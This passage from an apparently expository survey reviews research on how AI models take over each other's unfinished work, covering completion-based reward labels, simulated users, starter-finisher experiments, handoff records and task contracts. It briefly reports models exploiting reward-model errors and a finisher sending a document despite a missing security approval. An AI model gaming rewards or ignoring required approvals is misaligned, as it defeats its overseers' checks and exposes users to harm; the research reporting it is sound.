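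The reinforcement learning results are more convincing on this point. The 9B model learned more from the 2B prover than from a fixed earlier version of itself, and both provers soon became weaker than the model being trained. Adding the prover's advantages to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Combined with search, the trained 2B model also solved, within 16 or 32 attempts, some problems that the original model had not solved in 256.

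The claim that weak provers can help strong models rests on these experiments, because its proof relies on the faulty bound. But the experiments give little guidance for choosing a prover in advance, since the 9B model's best prover was the largest available in search and the smallest in reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose good provers automatically as the base policy changes, and suggest that training the prover and base policy together might work.

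### Progress or correctness

Zhang and colleagues' finding seems to point the other way. Their scoring model trained on completions was much worse at finding errors than the one trained on human labels, though the gap depended heavily on difficulty. The completion-trained model scored higher on grade-school word problems (74.0 against 68.2) but much lower on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (19.8 against 44.3).

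Zhang and colleagues blame the completing model's mistakes, which can make many hard labels wrong. If the completer has a 10% chance of success from a valid step on a hard problem, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labeled an error. If it is equally likely to recover from a wrong step, that step will be labeled correct 57% of the time. Consistent with this, the completion-trained model classified only 54% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions as flawless, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels.

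The completer's repairs are a particular problem when a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. On such solutions, a model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the first error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that these solutions become more common as problems get harder, so checking only final answers reveals less about the reasoning.

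They improved the labels by having a second model judge whether each step was correct, then keeping only solutions where both methods placed the error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data. Their final 7-billion-parameter scoring model, trained on the filtered data, scored 73.5 at finding errors and picked the right answer from eight solutions 67.6% of the time. Both results beat their earlier ones from human labels, model judgments or completions alone, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

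The two groups' results are compatible because the groups tested different things. Setlur and colleagues wanted more correct final answers and didn't measure whether the reasoning was valid. Zhang and colleagues used completions to estimate Q, not advantage, and tested their models on finished solutions instead of using the scores to guide search or training. They object that a continuation value is a poor measure of correctness. Setlur and colleagues accept this, and say a model may need to generate trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

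Completion labels are therefore better when only the final result matters, a program can check it, and the finisher resembles whoever will continue the task. Correctness labels are better when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof or a worked solution for students. They also stay valid when the finisher changes, whereas completion labels become outdated. A 2026 model may easily complete a solution from a step where a 2024 model rarely could.

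Some rubrics for correctness also consider progress. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a separate label for steps that are correct but redundant, which would usually have an advantage near zero. It also accepts a sensible step that turns out to lead in the wrong direction, while scoring by completions would penalize that step. It counts a correct step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, so its standard depends partly on the reader.

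Either kind of score can fail if a model trains on it for long enough. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can learn to exploit systematic errors in a process reward model, raising their scores without reasoning any better. The restated problems in Setlur and colleagues' experiment are a related failure, although there the model exploited the definition of the reward rather than an error in predicting it.

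### When a person supplies the next turn

A reply in a conversation is also an unfinished step, because its value depends on what the user does next. A clarifying question solves nothing by itself, so a reward for the immediate reply tends to undervalue it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored replies by simulating the rest of the conversation:

1. The assistant writes a reply.
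2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a particular goal and responds.
3. The simulated conversation continues for a few turns.
4. The reply's score is the average quality of the resulting conversations, based on success at the task, length and how engaging a model judge finds them.

In this rollout, a simulated user and the assistant finish the task together. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. A standard assistant writes a full program but makes several wrong guesses about what the user wants, while the trained assistant first asks which method to use. A score for immediate helpfulness favors the program, but one that covers the next two or three turns favors the question, because the user's answer leads to the right program.

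The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. With simulated users, the share of coding problems solved rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on math problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study of 201 people doing writing tasks, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time.

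Those results show that training against a simulated user can help real ones, but a later study had less success. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of one assistant and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a user. Another had the same starting model but further training on what real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people chose between the assistants' replies during writing tasks, following a protocol based on Wu and colleagues' study:

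| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with a role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with a user model based on real messages, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with a user model based on real messages, against trained with a role-played user | 57.3% |

Training an assistant with the role-played user made no detectable difference to real people, although the assistant's score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5. With the simulator based on real messages, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues also found that a larger model made the simulator based on real messages more useful for training, but didn't significantly help the role-played one.

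This doesn't overturn Wu and colleagues' result, because the later study used a smaller assistant, a different simulator and a different reward, and asked people to choose between replies instead of rating a whole conversation. But it shows that high scores with a simulated finisher can be very weak evidence of how an assistant will do with real ones. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing. On a separate benchmark of real requests, it made no significant difference for mathematics or coding, where success depends more on the assistant's own problem-solving.

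Direct comparisons also find large differences between simulated and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people replace the simulated customers in a test of customer-service agents. The researchers combined measures of behavior, task success and feedback into a similarity score out of 100. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which Wu and colleagues had used, scored 72.1. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected to the agents' mistakes, so the agents succeeded more often than they did with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) likewise found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

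Training on human messages didn't guarantee realism in Zhou and colleagues' test. UserLM-8B scored only 62.0, though it learned from the same kind of chatbot conversations as Suh and colleagues' better simulator. The test used customer service rather than open conversation, and UserLM-8B was also the smaller model. A simulator may have to learn from people doing the task in question. A realistic simulator also isn't necessarily useful for training, and Suh and colleagues tested usefulness directly.

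Scoring with an overly cooperative simulator is likely to overrate clarifying questions in particular. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of success if it answers at once and 90% if the user first gives a useful clarification, and we subtract 0.1 for the effort of a question. With a simulator that always clarifies, asking scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a real user gives a useful reply only one time in five, asking scores 0.58 − 0.1 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 for answering at once. Wu and colleagues' results contain hints of this problem. On a separate test, their assistant asked for clarification on about 28% of questions that were already clear, compared with about 10% before training. One participant in their writing study also complained of having to repeat information.

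## Model experiments: changing who finishes

Liu and Qian gave exact copies of unfinished work to different finishers to find out why reinforcement learning improves an agent. Training might make the agent better at reaching a promising position, at finishing from there, or both.

### Separating the start from the finish

The experiments use two versions of a model, one trained by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning (the RL version). Each version is used as both starter and finisher, which gives four pairings. As before, J(W, R) is the expected result when W starts and R finishes.

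The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a pencil on a shelf. The starter had up to 48 actions. After each one, a program searched the possible continuations to check whether the task was exactly two actions from success. If it was, the starter stopped and each finisher got its own copy of the situation, with two actions to complete the task. A run that never reached that point counted as a failure. Each starter made 120 runs, covering 30 tasks in rooms that were new to it.

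| Starter | Finisher | Starter got within two actions | Finisher succeeded from there | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitation | RL | 13.3% | 93.8% | 12.5% |
| RL | Imitation | 82.5% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| RL | RL | 82.5% | 96.0% | 79.2% |

The overall rate is the product of the two columns before it. Reinforcement learning improved both abilities. From the 115 states that either starter reached, the imitation version finished 56.5% of the time and the RL version 95.7%. The RL version finished from 45 states where the imitation version failed, and the reverse never happened.

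In one of those 45, the agent was already holding the pencil. The imitation version reasoned that it should go straight to the nearest shelf, but used its first action to look around. It used its second to go to the shelf and had no actions left to put the pencil down. One more action might well have been enough, so the gap between the finishers would probably be smaller with a higher action limit.

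More time would have helped less with the starts. Of the imitation version's 104 runs that never got within two actions of success, 102 ended in loops of actions that changed nothing. In a separate test in familiar rooms, the RL version got within two actions of success in 47.5% of runs using only eight actions, while the imitation version reached that point in 15.8% with all 48.

### Why a better finisher gains more after a better starter

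Switching to the RL finisher added 6.7 points after the imitation starter and 30.8 points after the RL starter. Most of this difference is due to how often runs reached a handoff. After the imitation starter, the switch added 50.0 points per handoff, but only 13.3% of runs had one (0.133 × 50.0 = 6.7). After the RL starter, it added 37.4 points per handoff, and 82.5% of runs had one (0.825 × 37.4 = 30.8).

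How much better finishing contributes to the RL version's 73-point lead therefore depends on the order in which we switch the starter and finisher. It contributes 6.7 points if we switch the finisher first and 30.8 if we switch the starter first. The finisher's contribution also depends on the start in the two-step example, where replacing a guesser with an expert adds nothing after the safe step but a full point after the risky one.

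Analyzing only the runs with a handoff would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the better finisher's gain would look smaller after the RL starter than after the imitation starter (37.4 against 50.0 points, a difference of −12.6). But the handoffs came from different sets of tasks. The imitation starter's 16 came from only six tasks, while the RL starter's 99 came from 28. If a starter gets close to success only on easy tasks, its finisher will look good regardless of skill. The difference is also very uncertain (95% interval −45.8 to 22.7) because the imitation starter produced so few handoffs.

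The scoring rule also favors Liu and Qian's conclusion, because the RL finisher never got to take over a run that was stuck in a loop. It might have rescued some of them, which would have made it more valuable after the weak starter. Their second test doesn't have this problem. In TravelPlanner, where agents gather information and write an itinerary, every run goes to the finisher just before the starter's last turn, and the finisher gets up to four turns of its own. The results, as percentages of 180 tasks, were:

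| Model size (parameters) | Imitation in both roles | RL finisher only | RL starter only | RL in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.1 | 14.4 | 7.8 | 33.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 20.0 | 29.4 | 38.9 | 58.9 |

The RL finisher still gained more after the RL starter at every size, although for the largest model the 95% interval for the difference barely excludes zero (0.6 to 20.6 points). The RL version helped more as the finisher with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but more as the starter with the 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and Qian don't call this a trend because it rests on three models with overlapping intervals.

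They also tested whether they could predict a pairing's results without running it. For each type of household task, they multiplied the gap between the two starters by the gap between the two finishers, measured on separate tasks. This predicted that the RL finisher would gain 20.7 points more after the RL starter, close to the actual 24.2. The errors for single task types ranged from −12 to +25 points and largely cancelled out, so the method predicts the average much better than the result for any one task type.

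### Recovering from a distraction

Liu and Qian's models all belong to the Qwen family, and their two versions share much of their training. A finisher may be worse at continuing from text unlike its own. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested this on 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an experimenter can insert other text partway through and let the model continue.

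For the *recoverability* test, Li and Goyal used 200 math questions that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts. They cut off the model's reasoning partway through, added "Wait. Let me think" and a passage of reasoning about a different question, and let the model finish. The original question stayed in the prompt. The models still got the right answer 74.9% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary math scores of the 15 but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model with much lower scores, recovered 98.4% of the time. Passages written by other models gave similar results, so the failures weren't specific to distractions in the model's own style.

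The position of the distraction made a large difference. Li and Goyal noticed that models usually open by restating the question, and guessed that this helps them find their way back. They repeated the test while preserving the model's original first paragraph. The table gives the average recovery rate over the 15 models:

| Where the distraction begins | Original test | Opening paragraph preserved |
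|---|---|---|
| At the very start | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| 20% of the way through | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| 40% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| 60% | 80.6% | 91.0% |
| 80% | 81.1% | 78.7% |

Preserving the opening paragraph prevented most of the failures caused by a distraction at the start, even though that paragraph adds no new information. A low recovery rate at that point is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recover through reasoning, since it may no longer have been answering the original question. AM-Thinking-32B remained fragile even with its opening preserved, averaging 57.1%.

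Training seems to affect this ability separately from ordinary skill. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from three different teacher models. The models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less well than the others, even though their ordinary scores were similar and the training data contained no wrong answers. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 points and closed the gap, possibly because it lets a model practice on its own failed attempts, which a collection of correct solutions leaves out.

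### Inheriting a wrong start or a right one

Finishers more often inherit a mistaken attempt at the right problem than a passage about another question. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 131 math questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The model's accuracy was 50.3% when it started from scratch, 38.3% when it had to continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong solutions, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a right solution.

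They then trained a copy of the model to continue from failed starts. The copy lost less from a wrong start but also gained less from a right one:

| Model | From scratch | After 30% of a wrong solution | After 30% of a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on failed starts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Which model finishes better depends on how reliable the starter is. If a share x of the inherited starts are right, the original succeeds (38.3 + 32.0x)% of the time and the trained copy (46.9 + 18.6x)%. The rates are equal when x is about 0.64, and the more skeptical trained copy is the better choice below that. This is only a rough guide, because each model continued its own solutions and the wrong starts weren't identical.

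### Help from a stronger starter

Li and Goyal's second test, *guidability*, measured whether a model does better when a stronger model starts the solution. They chose math problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and had it continue from the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. None of the ten models solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were hard for all ten. This is little if any gain, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has a success rate of 12.5%.

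Scores were higher when Li and Goyal chose the hard problems separately for each model, averaging 26.7%. However, 18.6% of the passages already contained the correct answer, so much of the apparent benefit could have come from copying it. Models did much better on coding problems, solving up to 47.3% of the shared hard set. But when Li and Goyal made them answer right after a long passage, without reasoning of their own, most did at least as well.

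On problems the models could already solve reliably, they still succeeded at least 98% of the time after taking over from the stronger model, so unfamiliar text wasn't the main obstacle. They could work from the stronger model's reasoning but seldom got further with it than they would have alone.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing a finisher that must answer at once with one that may continue reasoning. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, partly completed answers in the inherited text explained some of the benefit. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the finisher's own competence mattered more. When finishers could continue reasoning, partial solutions improved results on all the tests. Li and Goyal's result was less encouraging, but they deliberately chose problems that the finisher could hardly ever solve.

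Results also tend to be better when the starter and finisher belong to the same model family. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that Llama and Gemma models often fail to continue each other's math solutions coherently, even if the starter was confident. In *CoT-X* (2025), Qwen3 models made better use of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than DeepSeek-R1 made of theirs, so a model whose reasoning is useful to others isn't necessarily good at using other models' reasoning.

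### Changing a single turn

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of switching models just before the last turn of a conversation. They paired nine commercial and open models in every combination, with 200 conversations per test, and compared each finisher's result after a switch with its result when it wrote the whole conversation. The difference, J(W, R) − J(R, R), is the effect on finisher R of completing W's conversation instead of its own.

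One of their tests, Multi-IF, adds new instructions at each of three turns and measures whether the model has met them all by the end. GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two turns. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was about 8 points lower when it took over from GPT-5-nano. The starting model can affect this score directly by how well it handles the earlier instructions, so some of the 13-point gain may not come from better finishing.

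In the other test, CoQA, models answer a series of questions about a passage that stays visible throughout. The shifts were smaller, at about 4 points in either direction on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that finishers sometimes treat points from the earlier answers as settled, such as who "she" refers to, and don't check the passage again. About a quarter of the pairings on Multi-IF and slightly fewer on CoQA differed significantly from the finisher's own result, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance.

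Most of these shifts can be predicted without testing every pair. The sum of one number for the starter and one for the finisher explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The starters' numbers were moderately correlated between the two tests (about 0.6), but the finishers' were only weakly correlated (about 0.2). How well a model takes over in one kind of conversation therefore only weakly predicts how well it will do so in another, although nine models are a small sample for this comparison.

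A developer choosing a finisher instead needs to compare finishers that follow the same starter. On CoQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score of the finishers after GPT-5-nano, with 77.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest after GPT-5-mini, with 79.3 against Claude Sonnet's 78.3. These differences are well within the margin of error. The test gives good evidence that a starter can change a finisher's score, but not that it changes which finisher is best.

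### Which failures can still be rescued

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the task was already lost halfway through. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined competition math solutions from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues used. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of the points where reasoning went wrong came in the first 30% of the solution. The solving model then usually continued at length, with steps that followed sensibly from the mistake.

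Zhu and colleagues had the model continue several times from the last valid step of each failed solution. In more than 20% of these solutions, at least one new attempt succeeded. This share would grow with more attempts because a single success is enough, which is also why the hard labels described earlier are more generous than soft ones. The share is also specific to this small model, and a stronger finisher could probably complete many of the solutions that it couldn't.

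Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, studied 1,423 problems that small models had failed at least once. They had the models retry the problems and also changed how the models chose their next words. For example, they blended a model's next-word predictions with those of the same model before its final training, which in effect creates a different finisher.

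- For 43% of the problems, retrying was enough.
- For another 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and some other method raised the success rate by 5 points or more.
- For the remaining 20%, nothing they tried worked.

They also wrote a rule that chooses a method from statistical patterns in the failed attempts. In the middle group, it raised the success rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. Over all 1,423 problems, it did no better than retrying (37.3% against 37.2%), because it did worse on the problems where retrying would have worked or nothing would have. Choosing the best method for every problem would have reached 51.4%, so changing the finisher can rescue many failures, but the rule was not a reliable way to identify them.

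A finisher may also be able to undo earlier work. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes an experiment to measure the value of this option. Two copies of an agent start from the same failed state with the same record of what went wrong, but only one may return to an earlier step. If going back is easy, a bad step lowers the continuation value much less.

### Why saved runs give the wrong answer

Running every pairing live takes a lot of compute, so developers of systems that switch between models often rely on saved runs. To predict what would happen if model B took over from model A at step 20, they look up how B did when it worked alone. This is reasonable for single questions, but in a longer task B would inherit A's files and history, which B's saved run never contained.

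*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured the resulting error with two Qwen models repairing software. The experiment stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files, and continued once with the other model and once with the same model. The same-model continuation was a control, because a model doesn't always take the same actions when rerun.

After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the saved one about three-quarters of the time. Only 3% to 8% of the later situations in the saved run still matched what happened, compared with 27% and 74% for the two models' controls. Late switches were less disruptive, and 34% to 39% still matched. Kakade and Langford call this problem "measure mismatch", where experience collected under one policy may contain little information about the states another policy will visit.

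The evidence on final results is much more limited, because these small models solved at most 3% of the tasks alone. Five switches changed whether the task was solved, while none of the 359 controls did. Predictions based on saved runs missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that never happened. Always predicting failure would have been right about those two. The study clearly shows that saved runs describe the wrong situations, but five cases can't show how often this would lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

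### When the agents choose the handoff

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when the finisher would take over. Liu and Qian's program stopped the starter when it was two actions from success, a distance that no agent in ordinary use would know. *AgentBaton* (2026) hands over at 30% and 75% of a completed run, and *The Handoff Tax* (2026) sets the switch point by the difficulty of the task. Fixing the handover point in advance keeps the comparison between finishers fair, but it leaves out the starter's judgment about when it needs help.

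The starter's judgment about when to hand over can matter as much as the finisher's skill. Suppose a starter is on track in half of its runs, where it would succeed 90% of the time, and stuck in the other half, where it would always fail. An expert finisher would succeed in 90% of the on-track runs and 60% of the stuck ones. If the starter hands over every run, the pair succeeds 75% of the time. If it hands over only the stuck runs, the success rate is the same and the expert does half as much work. If it can't tell the difference and hands over half its runs at random, the rate is 60%. An experiment with a fixed handoff point can measure the expert's two success rates, but not whether the starter can tell which runs to hand over.

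An agent may also notice trouble too late. *Failure as a Process* (2026) separates three moments in failed runs by coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign that something was wrong. In one example, these came at steps 4, 7 and 14. An agent that asked for help at step 14 would have handed over the task seven steps after its own last chance to recover. A different finisher might still have rescued the run, especially if it could undo the earlier steps.

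The starters in these experiments also had no information about who would take over. They could leave good or bad positions by habit, but they couldn't choose a step to suit a particular finisher.

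## Model experiments: changing what the finisher is told

An agent that takes over unfinished work usually gets the files and some record of what has happened so far. To find out how much the record helps, researchers change only the record and keep the work and the finisher the same.

### Forms of handoff record

A handoff record can range from a few lines to a full log of every command, edit and test result. Many agents now routinely write summaries because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the system has the model summarize its work, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This process, *context compaction*, is in effect a handoff even when the same model continues the task. *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent" with progress, decisions, constraints and next steps.

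*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Most call for decisions and next steps, so a finisher who reads the summary may be unable to distinguish facts the summarizing model observed from plans it made up.

### Handoff debt

KC and Budathoki define *handoff debt* as the extra effort a finisher needs because the record of earlier work is missing or incomplete. To measure it, they had the model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 repairs to real software. They interrupted it after its first edit to the source code and again after its first test result. In the 31 tasks where a test failed and the model tried again, they also interrupted it after the first new edit. This gave 181 interruption points.

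At each point, three finishers took over with each of the four records in the table below, for 2,172 runs in all. The note with set fields listed the changed files, the latest test and its result, remaining doubts, edits that might need undoing and a recommended next action. All finishers could distrust the record, and their instructions warned them to check it against the files. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the median number of *agent events* in brackets. An event is an action by the finisher or a result from one of its tools.

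| Handoff record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Full log | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Note with set fields | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

Every kind of record reduced the finisher's effort, by 20% to 59%. In a follow-up with three different starters, the full log reduced effort in all nine pairings. Solve rates improved less, and the gains were less even. The full log significantly raised solve rates for all three finishers, but the summary and the note did so only for Devstral, the weakest. With the full log, Devstral's gap to Qwen shrank from 12.1 points to 3.3.

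Much of Devstral's gain came from not damaging finished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the files already passed the official tests. With the files alone, Devstral ended 14 of those 61 runs with a failing program, compared with only one when it had a summary. The summary added 17 solved tasks, including 13 from preserving correct work and only three from the 110 unfinished repairs. The full log helped more with the unfinished repairs, raising the number completed from 15 to 27.

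The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the full log, compared with about 10,000 with the summary or the note. Finishers given the log still read 50% to 59% less text over the whole run than those given only the files, because they needed fewer steps. On much longer tasks, a full log would become impractical. The effort figures don't include the work of writing the summaries and notes.

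Finishers with only the files needed the most effort when they took over after a failed fix. Qwen's median was 122 events at these points, compared with 101 after a first edit and 93 after a first test. By then the starter has run a test that failed and changed the code in response. The files contain the changed code but not which test failed or why the starter made the last edit, so the finisher has to repeat the investigation and may retry an idea that has already failed. Providing the full log raised Qwen's solve rate at these points from 35.5% to 48.4%, and Devstral's from 19.4% to 38.7%. Part of the extra effort probably reflects harder tasks, since the starter's first fix didn't work on them.

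No format was best for every task. Qwen solved one task only with the full log, and another only with the note, which identified the bug and the relevant test. It solved a third with the log or the summary but not with the note, which didn't make clear whether the tests had passed.

### When the files can replace a record

How much a record adds depends on how much of the earlier work survives elsewhere. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through and had each of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from that point, with only the compressed history and as many actions as the original run had left.

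Success averaged 56.7%, and ranged from 46.0% to 68.5% depending on which model wrote the summary. Some of these failures may be due to the tight limit on actions instead of the summary. The effect of a later handoff differed sharply between searching the web and writing code:

| Point of handoff | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
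| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

An agent searching for information keeps most of its findings in its history, so a summary written later in the task can leave out more of them. A coding agent's progress is mostly in the files. Early in a coding task, the summary was no better than having no record. Later it added about 14 points, probably because the files don't show which approaches the agent has rejected or what it meant to do next.

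Among failed runs, the finisher was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work when the summary omitted something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as settled were more common in runs that ended too early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their actions (46.0%). *Prune the Summary, Not the History* warns about this kind of error.

### The same record for different finishers

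In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record that works well for one finisher also works well for others. Their test set, HSC-Bench, includes 739 artificial tasks in which the finisher continues a conversation, handles a customer's order or reports on unfinished coding work. GPT-5 did the first part of each task, and GPT-4.1 wrote a structured record of the facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. Six finishers received either this record or the end of the transcript, cut to the same length as the record. A task's score was the share of its 8 to 17 requirements that the finisher met.

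The structured record raised the average score of five finishers by 3 to 8 points and lowered Kimi K2's by 3. It helped at least one finisher on 536 tasks, but all six on only 48. These counts exaggerate how much the finishers differ, because a finisher can't improve on a task if it already meets every requirement with the transcript alone, as GPT-5.4 did on 44.7% of tasks. Kimi K2's results are better evidence that the value of a record depends on which finisher uses it. The structured record raised Kimi K2's scores by 6.1 points on conversations but lowered them by 9.4 points on orders, while GPT-5.4 improved on both.

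The advantage of the structured record also depends on which details are scored. All six finishers met every requirement on more tasks with the structured record than with the transcript, by 7 to 12 points. But when the researchers also required the correct order status in one more field of the report, five of the six did worse with the structured record, though only one of those five differences was statistically clear.

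In a separate set of 300 tasks, finishers had to locate the code relevant to a software problem. The structured record helped all six finishers, because it kept 93.0% of the relevant file names that the starter had come across, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at locating code with the structured record, while GPT-5.4 was the best at continuing a task.

For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues also tried a prose summary, the whole history, and a record that gave the correct final state of the task:

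| What GPT-5.4 received | Average score | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3 | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7 | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 92.8 | 52.1% |
| Whole history | 94.5 | 57.9% |
| Correct final state | 98.3 | 85.3% |

GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement on 42% of tasks even when it had the whole history up to the handoff. This fell to 15% when it was told the final state instead of having to work it out. Most of the failures with the whole history therefore came from misinterpreting it rather than from missing information.

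In rare cases, finishers repeated an update that the record clearly showed was complete. In one task, the starter had already updated the address on an order, and only a report remained. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and submitted the report, but Qwen 3.5 Plus updated the address again and never submitted the report. On the 19 tasks where both the structured record and the transcript clearly showed the completed update, finishers with the structured record repeated it in 2 of 114 runs, both on this task, and finishers with the transcript never repeated it.

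### Defining what remains to be done

Repeating a payment does more harm than repeating an address change, which does little. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms which invoice to pay, the starter pays it, and another model takes over. The finisher must not pay again or switch to a different invoice, and it must not report success until it has sent the receipt.

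They call this problem *residual completion*. Let s be the state at the handoff, F the progress that the finisher has to preserve, and O the obligations still open. F includes choices the user has confirmed as well as completed actions. A continuation σ is valid if it meets three conditions:

Exec(σ; s) and Preserve(σ; F) and Complete(σ; O)

In other words, the finisher can carry out σ from s, σ leaves F intact, and σ fulfills everything in O. Their method for finding such a continuation has three stages:

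1. Before the finisher proposes anything, the system writes a contract that lists F and O. Nobody can change the contract after that.
2. The finisher submits a plan for all the remaining work, after trying it on a copy of the environment where possible.
3. The system checks the whole plan against the contract before allowing any changes. It then carries out the plan, and counts an obligation as fulfilled only when there is evidence from the real environment.

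The system checks the whole plan because checking one action at a time can't catch an omission. A check on each action could block a second payment, but if the finisher never tries to send the receipt, there is no action to block.

Deng and colleagues tested these stages on five sets of tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the starter and GPT-5.5 as the finisher. Each version took over from the same states:

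| Version | Average success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finisher takes over directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With the contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the contract and a full plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the contract, a full plan and checks | 70.8% | $38.80 |

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 58.5% on its own and GPT-5.5 averaged 69.6%. Having GPT-5.5 take over directly was barely better than letting GPT-5.4-mini finish. The full method matched GPT-5.5 at about a third of its cost. The contract, the part most like a handoff record, provided only 3.2 of the 11.9 points gained over direct takeover. The rest came from making the finisher plan all the remaining work and checking that plan.

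Deng and colleagues prove that a continuation their system accepts will satisfy the contract if the checks and evidence are sound. It will satisfy the user's original request only if the contract is complete. In an audit, the contracts included 62 of 68 required changes. The user had implied the other six without naming what to change. The system blocked four of the affected runs but wrongly reported two as complete.

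The method also preserves the starter's accepted choices, whether or not they were good. This protects a paid invoice, but it would stop a better finisher from reversing a bad decision.

### Requirements that turn into suggestions

A finisher can violate a requirement even when the record mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied office tasks with a rule that blocks an action, such as sending a document before a security review. One model reviewed the request and identified the rule. A model then wrote a handoff, and a finisher that could see the handoff but not the policy chose what to do. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs, so any later mistake came from the handoff or the finisher.

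| How the handoff treated the rule | Rule weakened or lost | Finisher chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summarized it but kept set fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

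In one example, the handoff described the missing approval as a formality to complete later. The finisher acknowledged that approval was missing and sent the document anyway.

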